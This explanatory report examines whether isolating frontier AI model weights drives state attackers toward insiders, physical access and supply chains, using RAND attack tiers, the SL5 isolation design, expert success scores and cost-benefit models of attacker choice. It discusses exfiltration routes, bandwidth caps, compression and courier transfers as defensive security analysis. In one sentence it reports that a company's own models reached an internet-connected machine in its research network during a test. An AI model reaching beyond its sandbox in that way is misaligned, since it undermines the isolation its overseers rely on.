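# Does isolating frontier AI model weights push state attackers towards insiders and physical access?

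## What isolating model weights means, and what is claimed about attackers

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, learned from very large datasets. They are stored as files that a computer loads to run the model, so anyone who copies the files can run it too. Security specialists have therefore urged developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, to isolate the weights. This means keeping them on systems with no outside network connection (an air gap) or with very few, controlled connections (tight segmentation), so that foreign states cannot copy them remotely.

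Isolation is meant to block the remote route, meaning attacks carried out entirely over networks without help from anyone at the target. It does less to stop human-enabled access, which relies on someone with legitimate access or someone physically present, either alone or in support of a cyber operation. A state that cannot get in remotely might recruit an engineer, place a contractor or tamper with a server on its way to the data centre. How likely that is depends on how much the state values the weights, what it can spend, and how much remote access isolation actually prevents.

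### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and of the data collection and research behind it. RAND, the American research organisation whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

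States can also steal the techniques and design know-how that AI companies use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, compares this know-how with weights. Stolen weights give a state a working capability immediately, while stolen know-how can improve several generations of its own models, but only if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

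Weights are also easier to lock up than know-how, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The weights of a frontier model are a few files, terabytes in size, and although many people use the model, hardly anyone needs to read the files in full. This makes isolation a serious proposal for weights, which it could never be for know-how.

### RAND's scale of attackers

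RAND sorts attacks into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation and matches each tier with a security level (SL) meant to stop it.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops them |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most |
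| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops them |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

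The wording is weaker for the highest levels, at the bottom of the table. SL4 "likely" works, while SL5 is described only as a level that could plausibly be claimed to work. RAND's experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a tier-5 operation.

The scale puts insiders, meaning people with authorised access, in tier 3 beside criminal syndicates. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although an insider has far less money and expertise and far more access. RAND defines the upper tiers by the attacker's resources, without assuming a route. The hundred people of tier 4 and the thousand of tier 5 already include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. If the network route closed, a top state would already employ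 the people it needed and would only have to decide whether this target was worth using them.

### An isolated network, part by part

The most detailed public design for isolation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published it in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft covering the measures that take years to prepare. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, and a rival state would have strong reason to want a copy.

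The design has an outer and an inner part. The outer part is a network for developing, training and internally using models, with no connection to any external network. It may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are small isolated networks that hold the weights and only the systems that must read them, such as those for training the model, running it or studying its internal workings. Each enclave stays within a single facility and has no network link to any other enclave. Enclaves run only approved code, which developers must first test and cryptographically sign, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where AI-written experiments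 can run in confined environments without full human review. Most research therefore happens in the outer network, with code passing into the enclaves and results passing out.

Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave per second. This physical limit holds even if monitoring misses a skilled intruder.

Transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the transfer rate. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to pass through an exit limited to 1 megabit per second. At 100 kilobits per second it takes about five years. RAND sketched a much tighter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers who need flexible access, and at that rate the same file would take about 570 years.

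These times are upper bounds, because an attacker can compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could cut a transfer from months to days, so the cap has to allow for it. RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size at most a tenth of the stored size, which would reduce the five years to six months and the 185 days to less than three weeks.

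Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the cap, which they say should depend on the size of the model and the attacker being defended against. They note that the approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that must legitimately cross the boundary. RAND's experts had already disagreed about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would interfere little with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to it.

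An air gap of this kind is also not completely sealed, because training data, code and hardware still have to come in. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate staging area and screen it, though by its own account no known screening is good enough against a sophisticated adversary. Transfers out of an enclave that exceed the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Because people handle these transfers, the defence also depends on the rules on personnel and hardware custody (physical control of equipment as it is made, shipped, serviced, moved or retired).

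### How far practice is from the design

The most widely known models cannot run in complete network isolation, because customers reach them over the internet. RAND named this as a basic constraint, and its SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from such isolation. Suppose a developer caps outgoing data at 1 megabit per second and each customer draws 5,000 words of text a day, at six bytes a word. The connection could then serve roughly 360,000 customers, and only if they spread their requests evenly around the clock. Leading services have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom also want images and audio. A developer can raise the cap to serve them, but doing so also shortens the time a thief needs to copy out the weights.

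The likely compromise is to isolate the newest models while they are used only internally, and to protect models served to users by other means. This would still matter a great deal if states most want the internal models. It would also leave copies of slightly older models on connected systems, where they would be easier to steal.

Practice has lagged even for internal models. RAND wrote in a 2024 report that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, later argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found that some developers had committed to securing weights against criminal syndicates and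 insiders, roughly the SL3 standard, while others had made no public security commitment. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's research network still contained a machine with internet access, which the company's own models reached during a test.

### The public record on weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026. But RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

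The clean record offers little reassurance, because a competent theft of weights might leave no public trace. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running state intrusions also go undetected for years.

With no confirmed thefts, nobody can compare how states stole weights before and after isolation. Evidence for predicting their routes has to come from other targets that attackers still wanted after defenders blocked one way in.

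### Three claims about attackers

The warning that isolation will push states towards insiders can mean any of three things. The mildest claim is that human-enabled access will make up a larger share of all attempts. A stronger claim is that the number of such attempts will rise, with more recruitments, placements and tampering than there would have been without isolation. The strongest is that this rise will be large enough to leave the weights as exposed as they were before.

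People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but an example with invented numbers shows how much they differ. Suppose that states make 100 attempts to steal a developer's weights, 90 of them remote and 10 human-enabled. One in 30 of the remote attempts succeeds, and one in ten of the human-enabled ones. After the developer isolates the weights, attackers make only ten remote attempts, and none of them succeeds.

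| Case | Remote attempts | Human-enabled attempts | Human-enabled share | Expected thefts | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before isolation | 90 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 98% |
| After: human effort unchanged | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 | 65% |
| After: human effort doubles | 10 | 20 | 67% | 2 | 88% |
| After: human effort quadruples | 10 | 40 | 80% | 4 | 99% |

In the second row, the human-enabled share has risen fivefold, although states have not approached any more employees. The mildest claim is therefore close to arithmetic, since blocking most of one route makes the other a larger share of what is left. That is a good reason to spend the next security dollar on people and hardware, but it doesn't justify leaving the network open.

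The claim that human operations will grow in absolute terms is a prediction about how states will behave, and it could be wrong. States might find these operations too slow, too costly or too risky to expand. If states do expand them, the effect on the developer depends on the measure used. If human effort doubles, the developer still faces half as many expected thefts as before isolation. But a copied file cannot be recalled, so a developer may care mostly about whether even one theft succeeds, and on that measure the doubling wipes out about two thirds of the gain from isolation. Human effort would have to quadruple to cancel the gain entirely in this example. That threshold changes with the success rates, so the argument depends heavily on how much human operations cost and how likely they are to succeed.

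RAND's report argues that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, such as human intelligence or physical access. That is true, but it means only that attackers can still use those gaps. The argument includes no prediction that more of them will, though readers could easily take it as support for the strongest claim.

An attacker whose route is blocked can respond in several ways. One is route displacement, in which the attacker keeps the same target but changes the means of reaching it, for example by recruiting an administrator of the weight enclave after failing to break in remotely. All three claims above concern routes to the same weights.

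Target displacement means that the attacker gives up the protected target and takes something else of similar use. The attacker might turn to distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of the protected one. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American developers have warned the authorities about this practice. The attacker might also seek know-how. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights, so a state that gave up on isolated weights and went after ideas might approach more researchers than before. The company would then see more spies and might blame route displacement, even though the spies were not after the weights.

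Isolation could also reduce theft by insiders through diffusion of benefits, which occurs when a protective measure reduces attacks it was not aimed at. The outgoing-data cap may have this effect because it limits anyone sending data out of the enclave over the network, however they got in. A recruited employee who has a valid login but cannot carry a storage device out of the building would need the same months or years to transfer the weights as a remote intruder. RAND noticed a similar effect in the opposite direction, where measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as employees. If such effects are strong enough, the human-enabled share of attempts could rise after isolation even as the number of human-enabled thefts falls.

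## Security designs and expert judgement: who can still reach isolated weights

An isolated facility still needs supplies, and it needs people to approve work on the weights, write the code that reads them, replace broken parts and clean the floors. These needs bring people and objects closer to the weights than a remote attacker can get once the network connection is gone.

The table lists the main ones and the control for each. Most of the controls come from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which places all of the isolated network's hardware and terminals in Red Zones. These are shielded rooms that meet the US government's construction standards for handling intelligence secrets.

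| Person or object | Access | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Weight custodians | Authority over operations on the weights and their encryption keys | A second person must approve each operation |
| Researchers whose code runs in the enclave | No view of the files, but their code can read them | Testing and signing of code; cap on outgoing data |
| System administrators | Control of the machines that host the AI chips | Chips that deny the host machine access to their memory |
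| Contractors who develop components | Influence over hardware and software before delivery | Background screening matched to their access |
| Vendor engineers | Hands on the equipment during repairs | Continuous escort and a log of all activity |
| Cleaners and guards | Presence near the equipment | Escort inside Red Zones; shielded racks |
| Replacement parts | A place inside the enclave for anything hidden in them | Supplier assessment, inspection, tamper detection |
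| Failed drives | Stored data that may leave the building | Encryption, and destruction under supervision |
| Transfer media | Large files, possibly whole models, in portable form | Encryption and physical safeguards in transit |

The entry for failed drives is based on ordinary practice because the SL5 draft has no chapters on maintenance or storage media. Thiergart and colleagues leave most other controls to existing high-security baselines.

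The entries for researchers and administrators depend on technology that is not ready. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an attacker could combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The leading commercial chips also do not fully control their own memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host machine's processor for part of their memory protection. Until chips improve, the data cap is the main limit on what a dishonest researcher or administrator can send out over the network.

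### How experts rated each way in

In 2024, RAND interviewed 32 experts to estimate how likely these routes are to succeed. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. Only two specialised in insider threats. With the experts' help, RAND's researchers scored 38 attack methods for each of the five attacker tiers. Scores run from 1, meaning a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

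The table gives RAND's scores for all human, physical and supply-chain routes, with four network routes for comparison. Routes with identical scores share a row.

| Kind | Route | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Exploiting software flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
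| Network | Social engineering (deceiving staff to gain access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Human | Bribery or cooperation; extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human | Placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human | Access approved by the organisation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
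| Physical | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical | Reaching company equipment kept elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Defeating hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
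| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On these scores, a state running a standard operation (tier 4) against a connected company has little reason to bribe anyone. Several network routes score 5, while bribery scores 4 and placing a candidate scores 3. An air gap reverses this order, because digital access to an air-gapped network scores only 2. The difference is smaller for a top-priority operation (tier 5), where digital access to an air-gapped network scores 4 and all five human-intelligence routes reach the top score of 5.

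This reversal fits the warning that isolation pushes states towards people, but the two scores are for different targets. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, but to assume a particular defence existed when scoring a way to beat it. The 2 is therefore for a company with a working air gap, while the 4 for bribery is for one with hardly any protection against insiders. A developer that builds a weight enclave would presumably also watch its staff more closely, and RAND did not score bribery at such a company.

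RAND also counted an operation as successful if it directly helped the attacker obtain the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to get them out. Recruiting an employee who supplies one useful login therefore counts as a success, just as recruiting one who hands over the files does.

A more basic limit is that the scores estimate whether an attempt would succeed, while the argument about displacement concerns how many attempts states would make. RAND asked its experts to allow for an attacker's willingness to accept a route's cost and risk, but to assume that the theft required that route. This assumption excludes a state's other options, such as waiting for a software flaw or stealing something else. The experts also have no before-and-after cases to draw on.

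The experts also disagreed widely about human intelligence, physical access and supply chains, the routes that matter most for this question, but little about ordinary network attacks. They differed more about the top two tiers of attackers than about weaker ones. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, so a one-point difference shouldn't carry much weight. The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders are a significant source of risk.

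Some of the scores may also be out of date. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and AI-specific attacks as liable to change very rapidly, but did not mark any of the human-intelligence or physical routes this way. If remote attacks have become easier since 2024, the table understates the benefit of isolation.

For RAND's later work on know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts rated human-intelligence threats to know-how as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, by contrast, RAND had given amateurs the lowest score on every human-intelligence route.

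File size probably explains much of the difference. A researcher can give away an idea over dinner, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, as *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out. A spy who wants the weights has to move data out of the building, and much of the SL5 draft is meant to prevent that.

### Controls on people

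Thiergart and colleagues assign every job in the company to one of five sensitivity levels. Level 1, for ordinary corporate access, involves a standard non-disclosure agreement and periodic criminal-record checks. From level 3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from level 4 they must also give notice of travel. Level 5 is for weight custodians, who face intensive monitoring on the protected systems and restrictions after they leave the company.

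Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for national security positions. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendor engineers and staff at level 4, needs a level-5 escort throughout the visit. People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors, which stops one person from slipping in behind another. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside.

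These rules would be hard to follow if read literally. Terminals on the wider research network must also be in Red Zones, so every researcher who uses one needs either level-5 clearance or an escort. A company with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them at the highest level or employ a great many escorts. Clearing them would give unescorted access to many people, most of whom don't need to touch the weights, while escorting them would take up the time of the people the company trusts most.

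Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a level-5 custodian. The company can enforce this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, RAND's lead author, explained why trust in individuals is not enough. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees is honest and gives them all full read access to the weights. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one thief. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people, given what the weights are worth and the pressure a state could apply.

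The same arithmetic shows how much a two-person rule can help. If the 50 employees work in 25 fixed pairs and a theft needs both members of a pair, the chance that at least one pair has two dishonest members is about 1%. If any two dishonest employees can arrange to work together, the chance rises to 26%, so most of the benefit depends on who controls the roster.

The government control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt suggests rotating these duties to make collusion less likely. Rotation makes it harder for partners to build trust, though it also means that most pairs of employees will work together over enough months. These figures assume that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, which is false if a state deliberately recruits two colleagues.

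The design still depends on choosing the right people, and Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". They describe the five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

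A private employer has no general right to search government intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and privacy law limits how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues name California and Illinois as states where monitoring may be difficult. They also do not settle how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the online draft in June 2026. Its vetting rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, now describes two ways to vet staff. In the first, the government investigates and clears them under a formal partnership, which the task force considers the strongest assurance. In the second, the company uses its own five-level system, which would still benefit greatly from government information.

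Nevo has proposed that two US agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for counterintelligence and security, develop the screening together. He noted that this might require exceptions to employment law and pointed to the rules of the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

### Controls on hardware

A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so they are exposed inside the AI chip while it is running, even if they are encrypted everywhere else. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the chip's processing cores and memory, possibly with a mechanism that erases sensitive data when it detects interference. They note that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. If a vendor engineer opens a server today, the main protection is an escort, who may not know enough about the hardware to recognise tampering.

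An attacker can also alter equipment before it arrives, as Soviet intelligence did with typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They ask developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Developers should also inspect critical parts before first use, with X-rays and electrical tests where appropriate.

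Developers would test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that the security features work. This should catch a design fault, which affects every chip. It is much less likely to catch a single altered chip, because a random 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including it. Developers depend on physical inspection, tamper detection and secure shipping to guard against that kind of tampering.

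The IAPS study suggests that this side of the problem has had too little attention. It draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and finds that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It identifies three neglected kinds of attack:

- reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions or power use
- tampering with equipment before installation, including cables, cooling and power systems
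- moving weights out through the main network, the management network or a hidden channel

The study recommends a dedicated security standard, government-funded research, sharing information about incidents and near misses, and moving the supply of key components out of China. It also argues for acting while companies are still building data centres, because retrofitting them later costs more.

The list of neglected attacks does not include recruited employees, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous they are. IAPS was looking for problems that are specific to AI hardware, need state-level skill and fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers, and ordinary recruitment doesn't fit that description. The study is useful here mainly because it shows how many outside firms are involved in a facility that may have no outside network connection.

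*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. It similarly concluded that the standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training.

Two of the gaps it found bear directly on insiders. First, existing standards do not adequately cover who may reach the systems that store checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training to resume after a failure. The second gap concerns the management network, which administrators use to control servers and update their built-in software. An intruder on that network could spread across a whole cluster, so an administrator in a modest role may have more access than the job title suggests.

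The foundation also found that, outside classified facilities, data-centre standards rarely recommend strong protection against leaking emissions, and that the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power. It recommended adapting existing government controls to AI, as Thiergart and colleagues did in the SL5 draft a month later. A comparison of documents can show what the rules leave out, but not which gaps states are using.

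### Weights that travel by hand

Isolation also creates a new task for people, who must use physical media to move anything too large for the data cap out of an enclave. A developer that trains a model in one building and wants to run it in another must carry the weights there.

The bandwidth cap does not protect weights during an approved transfer by drive. A 2-terabyte file would take half a year to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection, but a drive can carry it across a city in under an hour. For a recruited insider, the approved transfer could be the most practical way to get a complete copy out of the building.

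Training a single model across several sites would make such journeys routine. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, sites that synchronise their training once a day by exchanging physical media. If two sites each sent the other one shipment a day, they would make 730 shipments a year, and somebody would have to pack, carry and receive each one.

Encryption removes much of the risk, because a courier who steals a drive can't use its contents without the key. The thief would also need help from someone with access to the keys, or access to a machine at either end that is authorised to decrypt the drive. So the developer needs to keep the people who handle keys separate from those who handle drives, and to secure the receiving room as carefully as the sending room.

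The developer can also reduce shipments by doing more of the work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out summaries instead of full results, or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A higher cap would also reduce shipments, but it would let remote attackers extract the weights faster. Setting the cap therefore partly means choosing between trusting a network link and trusting couriers. Because the design relies on couriers, it creates an opening for human-enabled access even if no state changes its behaviour.

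### Which protection should come first

The argument for isolating the weights first is that more attackers can get in through the network than through insiders, so closing the network prevents many attempts. RAND gave even amateurs a 40% to 60% chance of advancing towards weights by exploiting out-of-date software, but less than half that chance through bribery. It also judged that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 tier-4 operations a year.

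Isolation also makes the personnel problem smaller, because fewer people need to read the weights. If each person has a 98% chance of being trustworthy, as Nevo assumes, cutting the number with full read access from 50 to five lowers the chance that at least one is a thief from 64% to about 10%. Better vetting is unlikely to achieve the same reduction if all 50 keep their access.

A developer can buy an air gap, but government-grade vetting requires legal powers that it cannot buy. RAND's experts thought that a top-priority operation would probably succeed by any of the human-intelligence routes, at least against a poorly defended company. If a developer completed the rest of the SL5 design but kept its present vetting, the most capable states would still have a promising way in through its staff. In that sense, personnel security could be what limits protection at SL5, and more spending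 on the network would not change that.

A wider survey of expert priorities does not settle the question. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society where progress was most important. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Personnel vetting was on the list but outside the top ten.

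Network isolation was not in the top ten either, so the ranking does not clearly favour technical protection over vetting. The two hardware measures are also partly meant to reduce the number of people a company has to trust. The top-ranked measure was a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which would directly target their willingness to attack.

Some of the people who wrote that ranking work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The studies also share many contributors. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report and is a senior author of the ranking, while Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote the ranking, the IAPS study and RAND's report on know-how. Three security executives whom RAND thanked in 2024, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, also contributed to the SL5 draft. Agreement among these works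 is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

Whether isolation or protection against insiders should come first seems to depend on the attacker. Against criminals and standard state operations, isolation should come first, because network routes are the most open and closing them also reduces the number of people with access. Against a top-priority state operation, neither is enough alone. RAND's experts gave such an operation a 60% to 80% chance of getting digital access even to an air-gapped network, and a higher chance of recruiting an insider.

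Secure buildings, suitable chips and new vetting powers all take years to arrange, so a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to work on all three at once. Escorts and two-person approval don't need new laws or chips, and a developer could introduce them on the day it closes the network.

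## Theory: how an attacker chooses between remote and human routes

RAND's scores don't show whether a state would try a given route. That depends on what the weights are worth to the state, how many people and how much money the attempt would take, and what else the state could do with them. Economists have a standard way of combining these factors, which they developed for ordinary crime and later applied to hijackers, terrorists and hackers.

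### When an attack is worth trying

The theory starts with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that criminals have much the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. In his model, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, applied this rule to hijackers, weighing the risk of capture and punishment against the possible gain. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and escaped. Seventeen similar attempts followed, with ransom demands averaging over $300,000, and all of them failed. The hijackers who went to prison were sentenced to an average of 43 years. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the expected returns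 were low enough to discourage further attempts.

For a state that wants a developer's weights, the rule says that a route is worth running when:

success probability × value of the weights > cost of the operation + (probability of exposure × damage from exposure)

The last term matters most for human operations. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), when an operation is exposed, the case officer (the intelligence officer who recruits and runs agents) faces expulsion at best, the agent faces prison at best, and the diplomatic fallout harms other operations. Mulligan, a RAND researcher, was once a CIA case officer.

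Defences change one side of this inequality or the other. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. Isolation mainly lowers the chance of success.

### One target, two routes

All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented and in arbitrary units. Each cost includes the expected damage from exposure. For instance, the 60 for the human route could be 20 to run the operation plus 40 for a 20% chance of exposure that would do 200 of damage.

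| Route | Success probability | Cost | Net return if weights are worth 1,000 | Pays if weights are worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, before isolation | 0.30 | 20 | 280 | 67 |
| Remote, after isolation | 0.02 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Human | 0.15 | 60 | 90 | 400 |
| Cyber operation with an inside helper, after isolation | 0.25 | 70 | 180 | 280 |
| Human, under a two-person rule | 0.05 | 60 | −10 | 1,200 |

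In the first case, a state can run only one operation, so it must choose between the remote and human routes. If the weights are worth 1,000, it chooses the remote route before isolation, because that route returns 280 and the human route returns 90. After isolation, the remote route returns nothing, so the state switches to recruiting an employee. This is the route displacement that the warning describes, but the developer is still better off because the chance of theft has halved from 30% to 15%.

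If the weights are worth only 300 to the state, it gives up after isolation. The remote route used to return 70 but now loses 14, and the human route loses 15. So whether the same air gap leads a state to recruit insiders or give up depends on how much it values the weights.

Under Becker's rule, an attacker also compares each route with the best alternative, which may be worth more than nothing. Suppose a state could gain 100 after costs by distilling the model through the model's public service, and 90 by recruiting an employee. It would choose distillation, even if the weights were worth 1,000.

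If one developer isolates its weights, a state's best alternative may be to attack the network of another developer with a model of similar quality. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) reviews models in which terrorists attack wherever the expected payoff is highest. A country that strengthens its defences can therefore push attacks onto its neighbours, which can lead to a wasteful race. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies facing cyber attacks, but only as a conjecture.

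### Running both routes at once

A large state can try both routes and needs only one to succeed. Suppose the two operations succeed or fail independently, and the weights are again worth 1,000. Before isolation, both fail with probability 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, so the state succeeds with probability 0.405.

The human operation adds less than it would alone, because 30% of the time the remote operation has already obtained the weights and a second copy is worth nothing. It adds 0.15 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 105 in expected value, or 45 after its cost, so the state still recruits even while the network is open.

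After isolation, only the human route is worth attempting, because the remote route would add 17 in expected value at a cost of 20. Human operations rise from half of all operations to all of them without any new recruiting, and the state's chance of success falls from 40.5% to 15%.

The incentive to recruit has still risen, because the net gain from the human operation has doubled from 45 to 90. This changes a state's behaviour only if the operation was not worthwhile before. In the example, behaviour changes for states that value the weights at between 400 and about 571. Below 400 a human operation is never worthwhile, and above 571 it was worthwhile already. Within that range, isolation leads a state to recruit a spy it would not otherwise have recruited, so the claim that human operations will increase can be true.

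Mulligan, writing about intelligence as a whole, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available, which raises the marginal value of human sources. He lists information in air-gapped systems among the things that perhaps only human sources can obtain. But he says the total amount of human intelligence could still fall.

The result is much worse for the developer if the state can repeat the human operation as often as it likes. Suppose each further attempt is independent, costs 60 and has the same 15% chance of success. The state then finds it worthwhile to run four human operations alongside the remote one before isolation, and six human operations after it. The chance of at least one theft falls only from 63% to 62%.

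This happens because the state keeps recruiting until another attempt isn't worth its cost, and that point depends only on the human route. Isolation still makes the theft more expensive, cutting the state's net return from about 375 to 263, but it hardly protects the weights, so the strongest version of the warning is nearly true in this case.

This result depends heavily on whether human operations can be repeated like this. An employee who reports an approach alerts colleagues and the authorities, which makes the next attempt harder. There may also be only a handful of people worth approaching. If the state could make no more than four attempts in either case, isolation would lower the chance of theft from 63% to 48%. Reducing the number of people who can read the weights lowers the odds of a dishonest insider and also limits how far a state can expand its recruiting.

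Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, studied an attacker who has two methods and needs only one success, against a defender who must stop every attack. Both sides choose at the same time, without seeing the other's plan. The attacker's best strategy is to vary its methods, even when one does more damage for its cost, and sometimes not to attack at all. By this reasoning, a developer shouldn't expect a state to abandon one route entirely because another looks better.

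### When the hacking needs a helper

An attacker can also combine the human and remote operations into one, in which an employee or contractor connects a device or opens a path that malicious software then uses. In the example, this combined operation succeeds 25% of the time and costs 70.

At a value of 1,000, this route returns 180, twice as much as the purely human route. It gives a positive return at any value above 280, so the state that had given up at a value of 300 now has reason to attack again, though for a return of only 5. A state choosing a single operation now has a 25% chance of success, compared with 30% before isolation, so most of the benefit of isolation has gone.

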